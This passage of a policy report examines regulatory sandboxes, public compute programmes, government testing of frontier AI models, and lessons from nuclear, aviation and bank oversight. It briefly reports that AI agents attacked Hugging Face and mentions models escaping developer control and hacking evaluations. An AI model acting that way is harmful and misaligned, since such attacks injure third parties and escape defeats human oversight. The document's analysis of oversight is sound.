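In September the Commission also proposed common principles for all kinds of sandboxes. The principles would not bind governments, but *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) calls them a "quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification".

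**United Kingdom.** DSIT's plan would go beyond advice by letting ministers modify certain rules for a limited time. Parliament would specify which rules, and would set "red lines" around others. The government intends these to include consumer protection, safety, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. Each participant would need a licence with its own safeguards, and the Lab could end a pilot at any time.

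British radiation rules require a registered professional to interpret medical scans, so an AI system can flag a suspicious shadow but cannot take legal responsibility for the result. A sandbox pilot could relax this requirement in a few hospitals while officials monitored the results. The pilot would also show how hard the red lines are to draw, because requiring a human to read a scan is itself a safety rule.

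In March 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that responses to DSIT's consultation would inform forthcoming legislation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The King's Speech in May then announced that a Regulating for Growth Bill would create the sandbox powers (Privacy Laws & Business, *New regulatory sandbox powers*). Meanwhile the government launched an advisory sandbox, starting with legal services. The data protection regulator, ICO (2026), says it is meant to give companies clear information on how existing regulations apply to new uses of AI. In September HM Treasury was still promising powers to test new technologies, including delivery robots (*Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026).

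**United States.** Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let a company ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation for two years, renewable for up to ten years in total. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, but the White House office could overrule a refusal. The bill has not become law and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

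Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in 2025, pairs companies that use generative AI with specialist firms that test their applications. It is closer to a testing programme than to the FCA's sandbox, because participants gain practice and advice but no exemption.

### An acne prescription in Utah

Utah's scheme can grant a waiver for a single product. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health to use an AI system to write first-time acne prescriptions, which the company says is a first in the United States. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

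Suppose the system mistakenly prescribes patients 40, 300 and 3,000 a cream that will irritate their skin. A physician can stop the prescription for patient 40 before the patient receives it. Patient 300 may have used the cream for days before a physician reviews the decision. A physician might never see patient 3,000's prescription unless it falls into that week's sample.

The early stages will reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. A mistake that affects one patient in 100 will almost certainly occur among the first 500. There is about a 61% chance that one affecting one patient in 1,000 won't, in which case supervision will loosen before anyone has seen it. That may be acceptable for acne creams, since most of their side effects are mild and stop when the patient stops using them. A stronger drug would need a longer first stage.

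The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the waiver at 12 months from the day Nolla makes the system available, and the parties can extend it. The office grants the waiver in consultation with the division that licenses Utah's professions. Nolla must still obey every law that the agreement does not expressly waive, including federal law. It can't use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm, and it can't sell patients' data. It may share data with outside auditors, but the office has to vet them, whereas the companies in the White House accord choose their own.

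Every party must sign any change to Nolla's plan, so neither the company nor the state can loosen the supervision alone. On this point the agreement is co-governance, although patients have no say in it. The contract is also public, which makes the terms of this acne-prescription trial more open than those of the federal review of the country's most capable AI models.

Under the agreement, the waiver is not an endorsement, and Nolla may not imply otherwise in its advertising. Nolla may still make factual statements about the pilot, and customers could easily take "authorised by Utah" as a sign of approval, much as investors seem to have done with the FCA's sandbox.

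Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications. The state added two pilots alongside Nolla's, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

### Why frontier models have stayed outside

No public record shows a sandbox covering a frontier model itself. The trials have covered products built for specific tasks, such as choosing an acne treatment or helping a law firm. Some of these products may well run on a frontier model, but the trials examine how the products perform those tasks, not the model's other abilities.

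In the United States and Britain, regulatory sandboxes have little to offer frontier AI developers, mainly because there are few rules to waive. A developer needs no licence to release a model. Prescribing is different because the law normally reserves it for licensed professionals, so Nolla had a strong reason to accept Utah's conditions. Britain's DSIT invites "global AI developers" to apply to its Growth Lab, but the Lab would supervise AI-enabled products and services that existing rules hinder.

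The EU has rules for frontier models, but its national sandboxes are for AI systems, meaning the products built on models. Small firms would get priority for the EU-level sandbox, which would put the largest developers last in line. A frontier developer can already discuss the rules with the AI Office in private, without submitting to a formal trial.

A sandbox's limits would also protect people less well from a frontier model. Limiting an acne service to 100 patients limits the harm to those patients, but one user of a model that is very good at hacking could harm millions of people outside the trial. The experimental models behind the Hugging Face attack had no customers. A trial of such a model would have to restrict what the model could reach on the internet as well as who could use it.

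The closest equivalent to a regulatory sandbox is a staged release, such as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June, but OpenAI had no agreed test to pass, and outsiders had no contract to read. If a country required licences for frontier models, it could use a sandbox to let a developer release a model to a few organisations under published conditions before deciding whether to grant a full licence.

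### Learning or exemption?

Supporters say that a sandbox lets regulators see how a technology works before they write permanent rules for it. For example, Britain's medicines regulator runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock. One participant, TORTUS, makes software that listens to a doctor and patient and drafts the clinical notes. The regulator is using the trial to explore how the company can keep improving its models without a slow approval for every update, which it could not easily learn from an application. Regulators in the advisory AI Growth Lab will also look for unintended barriers in their own rules, according to *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*.

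Critics see sandboxes as a way to remove protections without openly debating them. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* calls Cruz's bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill deserves this criticism more than Utah's agreement does. It would apply to regulations across the federal government, with waivers that could last ten years, and would let political appointees overrule the agency that knew most about the risk. Utah's waiver covers one product for one year and leaves the company liable for injuries.

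The UK plan falls between the two. Its red lines are a serious safeguard, but DSIT wants the Lab to turn successful pilots into permanent reforms and does not ask it to recommend stricter rules when a pilot goes badly. Regulators would also face pressure to judge pilots successful. Pinsent Masons explains that the same bill would make them give more weight to economic growth, although without undermining core objectives such as safety. Constant revision also has a drawback. *Testbed Europe* (2026), published by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, argues that the AI Act's openness to experiments makes its rules less stable.

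So far, there is much better evidence on what sandboxes do for companies than on what regulators learn from them. The FCA study measured companies' investment, survival and patents, and a regulator could improve all three while learning nothing about the risks to customers. Regulators may have learned a great deal that no one has measured, but a government that wants to waive safety rules because of that learning should be able to give examples of it.

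Utah could produce such evidence with little extra work. Its physicians will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions anyway, so the state could publish how often they reject the AI's choice. The state would learn more if, for some patients, the physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's answer, because a busy doctor asked only to approve a reasonable suggestion will tend to do so.

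## Public and private access to computing power

Governments can offer the largest developers more than relaxed rules, such as land, electricity and finance for data centres. Companies, in turn, own most of the world's AI chips, which public researchers and government testers need. The resulting deals differ in who gives what:

| What changes hands | Examples | Who allocates it | What the giver wants in return |
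|---|---|---|---|
| Companies give computing time or model credits to public researchers | National AI Research Resource, Genesis Mission | A US government agency picks the projects | Future customers and goodwill |
| Governments give companies land, power, finance or machine time | Britain's AI Growth Zones and Sovereign AI Unit | Ministers and officials | Investment and jobs at home |
| Governments build their own capacity to test and study models | AISI's share of a British supercomputer | The institute itself | Evidence about the models |

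### The National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's university research, launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, following an executive order by President Biden. Researchers and teachers apply with a project, and successful applicants get time on a supercomputer or credits for a company's cloud service or models. NSF and the Energy Department chose the first 35 projects that May, according to CDO Magazine (2024). Companies supplied only part of the computing power, since some of it came from federally funded machines such as Frontera in Texas.

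At the launch, Nvidia promised $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. According to NSF, Voltage Park, a cloud company, later gave one million hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. At $2 to $3 an hour, a common rental price in 2025, that gift was worth $2 million to $3 million. Donors generally value credits at what customers would pay, which is more than it costs to provide them.

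In its launch announcement, NSF suggested that working with researchers could create "new markets and revenue streams" for companies. For example, a student who learns on one company's cloud may later become its customer. This is an ordinary commercial motive, and it does not give the company a say in what the student studies.

The National AI Research Resource pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to GovExec (2026). By September 2025 it had served more than 400 research teams, with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners (CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*). A year later NSF counted more than 800 projects. NSF has now put the San Diego Supercomputer Center and a partner centre in Texas in charge of daily operations.

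The new operations centre can receive up to $35 million over five years. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* explains that this money pays for managing the resource, not for research or new machines. NAIRR therefore has a permanent office but still has to get its computing power from companies and other public programmes. In August 2026 NSF also announced $100 million for regional hubs that would give more researchers access to compute.

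### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has attracted far more from companies. President Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The department's national laboratories already own some of the world's fastest supercomputers. In December the department put $320 million into a platform meant to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering, according to its *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025).

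Eight days after that announcement, the department revealed memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025) reports that all 24 either had responded to a public request for information or already had relevant projects with the department. Anything they produce for the mission must be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one manufacturer's chips. This condition is useful because it makes it harder for a supplier to lock the laboratories into its own products. But the memoranda may not oblige companies to do much. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as an agreement to "explore opportunities" for further work.

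Larger commitments followed in July 2026, when the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million from members of the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which companies and others contribute. By October, companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis* (Wilkinson, 2026). That is more than seven times what the department itself invested in December 2025, although the comparison leaves out the value of the laboratories' existing machines.

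The Department of Energy chooses the projects and had selected 297 by the end of the first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026). Nvidia says there were more than 5,000 proposals (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026), so roughly 6% were selected. The announcements do not cover how much say a donor has over which projects use its credits.

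The source of the public money is also disputed. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that the mission's director, Darío Gil, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. If those reports are right, scientists have lost some of their other funding just as companies have begun offering credits, which will make the credits harder to turn down.

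### Public machines in Britain, Europe and California

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) depends less on gifts because the government paid for its main machines. The first phase cost £250 million and produced Isambard-AI in Bristol and a smaller supercomputer in Cambridge. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises over £1 billion more to make the resource twenty times as powerful by 2030.

UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, allocates much of the time on Isambard-AI, measured in GPU-hours (one hour on one AI chip). A researcher can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours for an initial project, and a small company up to 20,000. According to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, larger projects can get between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours over six or twelve months, but no money to pay staff. These projects have to fit priorities such as nuclear fusion, medical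 research and "AI-driven research". AI safety is not on the list, so an applicant would have to fit it under another heading.

*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) cites an official evaluation that found 43 universities had run 414 projects on AIRR. About two-fifths of users said AIRR had led to innovations, products or services. A comparison with applicants who did not get time would be better evidence, since some users might have made the same advances on other machines.

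A second official study estimates that British users need 33 to 40 billion GPU-hours a year. Isambard-AI could supply at most 48 million, with every chip running all year. The study also reports that national programmes meet about 15% of demand, which can't be a share of those hours. The 15% figure may come from the study's survey of users, which Salmon notes probably over-represents people who use the national machines.

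The government also gives some of this time to companies. Its Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies, can offer each one up to one million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI (University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*). The unit allocates its share of the machine itself. According to the evaluation, these new users were already starting to strain the machine's capacity.

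The government offers AI Growth Zones for the largest data centres, where it helps companies get land and electricity. DSIT wants each main site to have at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and at least one to exceed a gigawatt. In return, it hopes for private investment, local training and more computing power in Britain. The roadmap similarly describes partnerships with Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere as a way to give Britain a "stake" in frontier AI and keep the companies in the country. OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with the government covers both possible investment in data centres and sharing technical information with AISI, but doesn't make either a condition of the other.

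The EU's AI factories are centres built around public supercomputers, where researchers, start-ups and other small firms can apply for computing time. EuroHPC, the European partnership that oversees them, had chosen 19 sites by October 2025. Britain belongs to EuroHPC, so British researchers can use some of the centres too.

California's CalCompute is still a plan. If the state provides the money, SB 53 calls for a consortium to design the public cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. The consortium would include academics, labour representatives and consumer advocates, so people outside government and industry would help design the cluster, though the legislature would still decide whether to build it. Their involvement is closer to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter's idea of co-governance than anything in the American or British programmes.

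### Could Isambard-AI train a frontier model?

Suppose a training run needs 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's and New York's laws, and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

1. In an hour, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations.
2. The whole run therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours.
3. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, so if it did nothing else it would need about 12,700 hours, or 530 days.

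The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* gives a much higher advertised speed of over 21 exaflops, or 21 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, each chip would perform about 3.9 × 10^15 operations a second, nearly ten times the rate in the example, and the run would take about 55 days. But the advertised speed is for low-precision arithmetic under ideal conditions. Training usually needs some higher-precision arithmetic, and the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. The run would therefore probably take much closer to 530 days than to 55.

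No ordinary user could have the machine for that long anyway. The largest project allocation, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would cover 2% of the run, and Voltage Park's donation to NAIRR would cover about 1.4%. If the government meets its 2030 target, the whole of AIRR could complete the run in about 27 days. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power than this run, so Britain would have enough to train a model of their size, though not necessarily the data or the staff. By 2030, developers will probably be using more computing power to train their models.

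Testing a model takes far less computing power than training it. Training processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and because it also adjusts the model's weights, each token takes about three times as much computation as when the finished model answers a question. If a model was trained on 30 trillion tokens, a test that uses 50 million would take less than a millionth of the training compute. A thousand such tests would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about seven hours, and probably less, because an agent keeps rereading the same text and the computer can reuse some of its earlier work.

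*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. A thousand attempts at the average price would cost about $10,000, whereas the training run would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The computing power needed for testing is rising, however. The AI Security Institute found that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when it raised the token limit from 10 million to 50 million. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that the newest models kept improving beyond 100 million. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably manage hacking tasks that take a skilled person around 40 minutes, and with 50 million it managed tasks of around four hours. Tasks that take a person a week can use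 billions of tokens.

A tester that runs short of money may therefore conclude that a model is safer than it is. It could save money by trying each task fewer times, but then a single lucky or unlucky attempt would affect the result more. This is a practical problem for CAISI, whose entire budget is $10 million a year, even though testing needs only a tiny fraction of what a developer spends on training.

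### AISI's share of the machine

In 2023 the UK government promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, priority access to the new supercomputers. The 2025 roadmap guarantees AISI a dedicated share, which it can divide among its own projects. AISI therefore doesn't have to persuade a research funder that a test is worthwhile, or compete with start-ups for computing time. The roadmap doesn't specify the share's size, which will matter more as other demand for Isambard-AI grows.

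AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by spring 2026, according to DSIT's annual report. It has its own chips but still depends on developers for access to closed models, which normally run on servers the developer controls. AISI could run such a model on Isambard-AI only if the developer handed over the weights, and no law requires developers to do that. A bigger supercomputer would therefore not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1.

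Public computing power is more useful for studying open-weight models, which researchers can examine without anyone's permission. The AI Security Institute found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With enough chips, a public laboratory can examine such a model's internal workings, retrain it and test which safeguards still work. It can study dangers that the best closed models posed about half a year earlier, but may miss new ones in the latest closed models.

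### Do compute deals carry safety conditions?

The clearest link between compute and safety is in the settlement that ended the export controls on Anthropic. The settlement included computing power for government tests, but the government gave the company no land or electricity in return.

President Biden came closer to attaching safety conditions to public support. In January 2025 he signed an order that offered companies federal land for AI data centres and called for them to evaluate the national security risks of models developed there. Trump revoked it six months later.

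The announcements about Genesis concentrate on science, energy and national security, and leave open whether the memoranda also contain safety terms. Britain's roadmap requires attention to cyber security and sustainability as AIRR grows, but its stated goals for the Growth Zones are mainly economic. SB 53 makes safety one of CalCompute's purposes, so California may end up with the most explicit commitment to safety if it ever builds the cluster.

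A government could also make its help with a data centre conditional on access to models for testing. Suppose Corvane, an invented developer, wants a British site with 500 megawatts of power. The government could offer a faster grid connection if Corvane agreed to submit every model trained there to AISI a month before release. The faster connection would be worth far more to Corvane than the cost of the tests, and AISI would gain a contractual right that it lacks today. The contract would also need a penalty in case Corvane broke its promise once the data centre was running. A large payment, secured in advance, would be a more believable penalty than cutting off the power, which would hurt every customer who uses the site.

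Corvane could undermine this plan by training its models in another country and using the British site only to serve customers. DSIT says that training depends less on location than running a finished model does. The condition should therefore cover any model that Corvane runs at the site, wherever it was trained. Corvane might still prefer a country that set no conditions. Competition between countries for data centres would weaken Britain's bargaining power, which would also depend on how badly the company needed electricity. Even so, a government should at least ask for testing access before agreeing to help power a frontier developer's data centre.

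### Dependence on donated compute

Companies made more than 90% of the notable AI models that Stanford University tracked for 2025 (Klosowski, 2026, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*). Researchers who want to study these models usually depend on the companies that made them. There is little direct evidence on whether donated compute changes what researchers publish, but their incentives depend on the kind of gift.

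A researcher who relies on credits for OpenAI's models has more to lose by criticising the company than one who uses chips from Voltage Park, because the next project may need more credits. With model credits, the company also controls the model being studied. It can change the model, withdraw it or refuse to provide a version without safeguards, and another team may then be unable to repeat the experiment.

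A public agency can weaken the link between donor and researcher by choosing the projects itself, as agencies do in NAIRR and Genesis. In Gujarat, a central fund similarly paid auditors in place of the factories they inspected. But a donor unhappy with the research could still give less to the whole programme the next year, and researchers may avoid subjects that no company wants to support, even if no proposal is ever refused.

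The government itself could come to depend on the donations. The bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would put the Energy Department in charge of compulsory tests of advanced models. Under Genesis, the same department has welcomed large commitments from developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If it also tested their models, it would need to separate its testers from the staff who seek those commitments, and pay for the tests with public money.

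Supporters can reply that most academics could not study large models without this help. NSF says that NAIRR made possible research and teaching that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". NSF has an interest in praising a programme it runs, but the price of compute supports its claim. Even a million GPU-hours, a small amount for a developer, would cost more than most university research grants. A strict rule against donated compute would leave almost no one outside the companies able to study their largest models, which would be worse than some dependence on the companies.

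That argument shows that researchers need compute, but not that donors should set the terms. Klosowski wants agreements to spell out what each partner gets back. They should also rule out donor powers such as vetoing papers or cutting off a project because of its findings. A company could still refuse to renew its gift, so NSF would need enough money of its own to let the affected projects finish.

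## What nuclear power, aviation and finance show about shared oversight

Like university researchers who depend on the companies they study, regulators of nuclear power, aviation and banking have for decades relied on the companies they oversee for information, expertise and sometimes staff. This reliance helped make nuclear power safer, but some aviation and banking regulators came to trust the companies too much.

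### Persuasion first, with penalties behind it

The best-known theory of why cooperation can work comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which Ayres and Braithwaite argued that American business regulation was often ineffective even though it was more adversarial in tone than regulation elsewhere. They recommended an enforcement pyramid that combines persuasion with sanctions. Regulators mostly use the cheap, gentle measures at the wide bottom, and move up towards coercion when those fail. In Braithwaite's example of Australian nursing homes in the 1980s, an inspector who finds too few nurses on the night shift might first talk to the manager, then send a written warning, fine the home, stop it from taking new residents, and finally withdraw its licence.

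The upper steps matter even if the regulator rarely uses them. A manager who knows a fine comes next has a reason to fix staffing after a conversation with the regulator. The regulator needs the middle steps too. If its only penalty is to close the home and move fifty frail people, everyone knows it will tolerate a lot before doing so.

American oversight of frontier AI lacks most of those intermediate steps. The Commerce Department went almost straight from CAISI's cooperative testing to the export order of June 2026. The EU's AI Office is closer to the theory because it has several steps between dialogue and a fine.

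A regulator that starts with persuasion assumes that everyone can survive if persuasion fails. That assumption is reasonable when a company publishes a safety document late, but much less so when a model could help someone build a weapon. Braithwaite calls starting with persuasion a presumption, which leaves room for exceptions.

### How capture happens

Cooperation also brings officials and companies closer, which can lead to regulatory capture even without bribery. An agency that needs technical experts hires them from the industry, and *Law Proofing the Future* cites research on how such hires can bias the agency. An agency that can't measure a risk itself has to accept the company's measurement, and perhaps the company's view of which risks matter. Officials whose government wants a strong national industry may also come to see a delayed product as their own failure.

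*From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes a dilemma for AI regulators, who need to collaborate with the same few companies they have to guard against.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which issues a government considers, came up in 15 interviews, control of information in nine, and officials deferring to the industry because of its status in seven. For *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 cases of similar patterns in 100 news stories about four AI events between 2023 and 2025. One of the researchers acknowledged to Holyrood, a Scottish politics magazine, that they could not draw a causal link.

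Interviews and news stories can show where influence might enter, but not whether a government would have decided differently without it. That is easier to establish after a disaster, when investigators can demand the documents.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public turned against the whole industry, including utilities that had done nothing wrong. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects their plants. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main study of INPO, takes its title from the fact that an accident at one utility's plant could turn the public against them all.

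The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies and described its methods in a 2011 report. About 20 people inspected each plant every two years and spent two weeks on site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. INPO then graded the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

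Bad grades also cost utilities money, because their jointly owned insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charged well-graded plants less. It would probably also have stopped covering a utility that left INPO. INPO could hire good people because it matched the industry's salaries. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, about ten times CAISI's current budget.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were sleeping on the job. The owner did not fix the problems, despite more inspections and stern letters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut down. When the owner proposed a plan to restart it, an INPO panel criticised the plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs. Peer pressure worked at Peach Bottom partly because a public regulator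 could close the plant.

The industry improved. INPO's chief told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical reactor's output had risen from 63% of the maximum in the 1980s to about 91%, and that automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year to none, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO was only partly responsible, because federal regulation also became stricter after the accident and utilities had a commercial reason to improve. INPO estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

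INPO does not publish its grades. Secrecy probably helps plant managers be frank, and it is easier to accept because the NRC inspects the same plants separately and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has still questioned how impartial INPO can be when the industry funds it.

That arrangement is now under strain. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Many of the newcomers are start-ups with novel designs. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less, which its chair justifies partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Reducing inspections is risky because INPO's influence has depended on a strong regulator.

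### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The oil spill commission also praised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for letting engineers employed by manufacturers such as Boeing approve technical data on its behalf, which it called a good example of "sharing" experts. Flying had become much safer during the decades when the FAA worked this way, so delegation does not always fail.

Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and most pilots did not know it existed. In the first crash, it activated more than 20 times while the crew tried to keep control.

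Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the 737 MAX. Their report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), states that in 2016 a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data. The employee did not pass these concerns on to the FAA, and Boeing did not properly address them. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, while federal guidance assumes a response within four. No rule required Boeing to disclose that result. The company was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model.

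The problem extended to the FAA. The committee found several cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts on safety questions at Boeing's urging. In a draft staff survey, 49% of the FAA employees who responded believed the agency would not address safety concerns.

A separate audit, the Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), is in some ways more worrying. It found that although Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA could have refused to certify the plane, but it did not know enough to see that it should.

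Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face penalties. The agency must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of critical design features. Boeing can still employ the people who check its aircraft, but it has less control over who they are and what the FAA learns. In June 2026 the auditors still listed two of their 14 recommendations as open, including an update to the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft models.

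### Examiners inside the banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed some of its supervisors in offices at the largest banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why supervision had failed. Beim got unlimited access on the condition that his results stayed secret, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

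After interviewing dozens of employees, Beim concluded that the biggest obstacle was the New York Fed's own culture. Examiners saw problems but did not act on them because they were afraid to contradict their bosses, who often watered down findings to reach a consensus. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) quotes his report on how "demoralizing" it was when a bank complained about an examiner and senior managers didn't support them. Examiners also needed the same bankers' help every day. Understandably, many thought a "non-confrontational style" would help them get information, according to Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*.

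Tarullo (2026) describes a fair degree of consensus that outdated rules and the banks' own risk management were mainly to blame for the crisis, and Beim's report doesn't show that timid examiners caused it. On-site supervision also has supporters, including some bankers. In 2009 John Mack, who ran the investment bank Morgan Stanley, said of the big banks that "we cannot control ourselves." He said that having about a dozen regulators in Morgan Stanley's offices forced the firm to watch its risks, according to Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules.

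Other banks had faced even weaker supervision. From 2004, a voluntary Securities and Exchange Commission programme let large investment banks assess their own risks. The commission's chairman ended it in 2008, after Bear Stearns failed, and called it "fundamentally flawed". The programme had too little power, whereas the New York Fed's on-site examiners were reluctant to use the power they had.

INPO's inspectors usually cover four or five plants a year, so they depend less on any one plant's goodwill. Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators would be safer if the evaluators rotated similarly and someone other than Anthropic chose their successors.

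### Does the comparison hold for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes the work on domestic AI safety regulation as "quite optimistic" about adapting proven frameworks from older industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers civilian nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because an accident in either could cause more harm than ordinary compensation can cover.

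*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes the most detailed case. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that one careless developer could ruin the reputation of all the others, as happened in nuclear power after Three Mile Island. He thinks the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. He therefore wants governments to require insurance against catastrophes, preferably from an insurer that the developers own together. That insurer could then police its members, as in nuclear power.

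Insurance alone may not be enough to make companies police one another. Nuclear plants had liability insurance before Three Mile Island, and since 1975 the law had made operators share the cost of a very large accident, but they set up no effective body to police one another until after the meltdown. AI developers may not feel exposed to one another's accidents either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, yet OpenAI released new frontier models within two months, and there is no sign that customers stopped buying from the industry.

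James Ellis, who used to run INPO, doubts that other industries can copy it. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), he points out that utilities were mostly regional and competed little, used nearly identical technology and had few trade secrets. Frontier developers are even fewer than nuclear utilities were, which should make them easier to organise, but they compete fiercely. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's report because the evidence could help other developers, so it is very unlikely to let Google's engineers inspect its laboratories for two weeks. AI also changes too quickly for INPO's timetable, since a developer might release several generations of models between inspections.

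Safety is also often less profitable in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity, but a stricter filter on a model can block harmless requests and annoy paying customers.

The government also has competing interests. In the 1970s Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so by 1979 the NRC did not have to promote the industry it regulated. But CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and other agencies buy the models CAISI tests. Trout notes that administrations of both parties increasingly see AI as critical to national security and the economy. These interests could make officials reluctant to block a model, although the June order cut off even the National Security Agency.

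The strongest reason to distrust the comparison is that nobody can yet say reliably what a safe frontier model looks like. An INPO inspector has often spent years at a similar plant and can recognise a badly run control room. The industry can also count shutdowns and measure workers' exposure to radiation. There is no equivalent measure of the risk that a model will help with a weapon or escape its developer's control, and years without a disaster would prove little. Developers could therefore give one another good grades in good faith and all be wrong. The FAA's failure over MCAS came from this kind of gap. Its process did not deal properly with new technology in a familiar aircraft, and in frontier AI most of the technology is new.

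The failures of the FAA and the New York Fed are a better guide to frontier AI than INPO's success. INPO depended on similar plants, little competition and a shared crisis, none of which frontier AI has. The FAA and the New York Fed failed because they relied on companies for information and their staff had reasons to avoid conflict with those companies. AI testers already face both problems. Testers need their own experts, a legal right to information, and managers who support them when a company complains. Auditors whom developers choose and pay have even more reason to avoid conflict than the Fed's examiners did.

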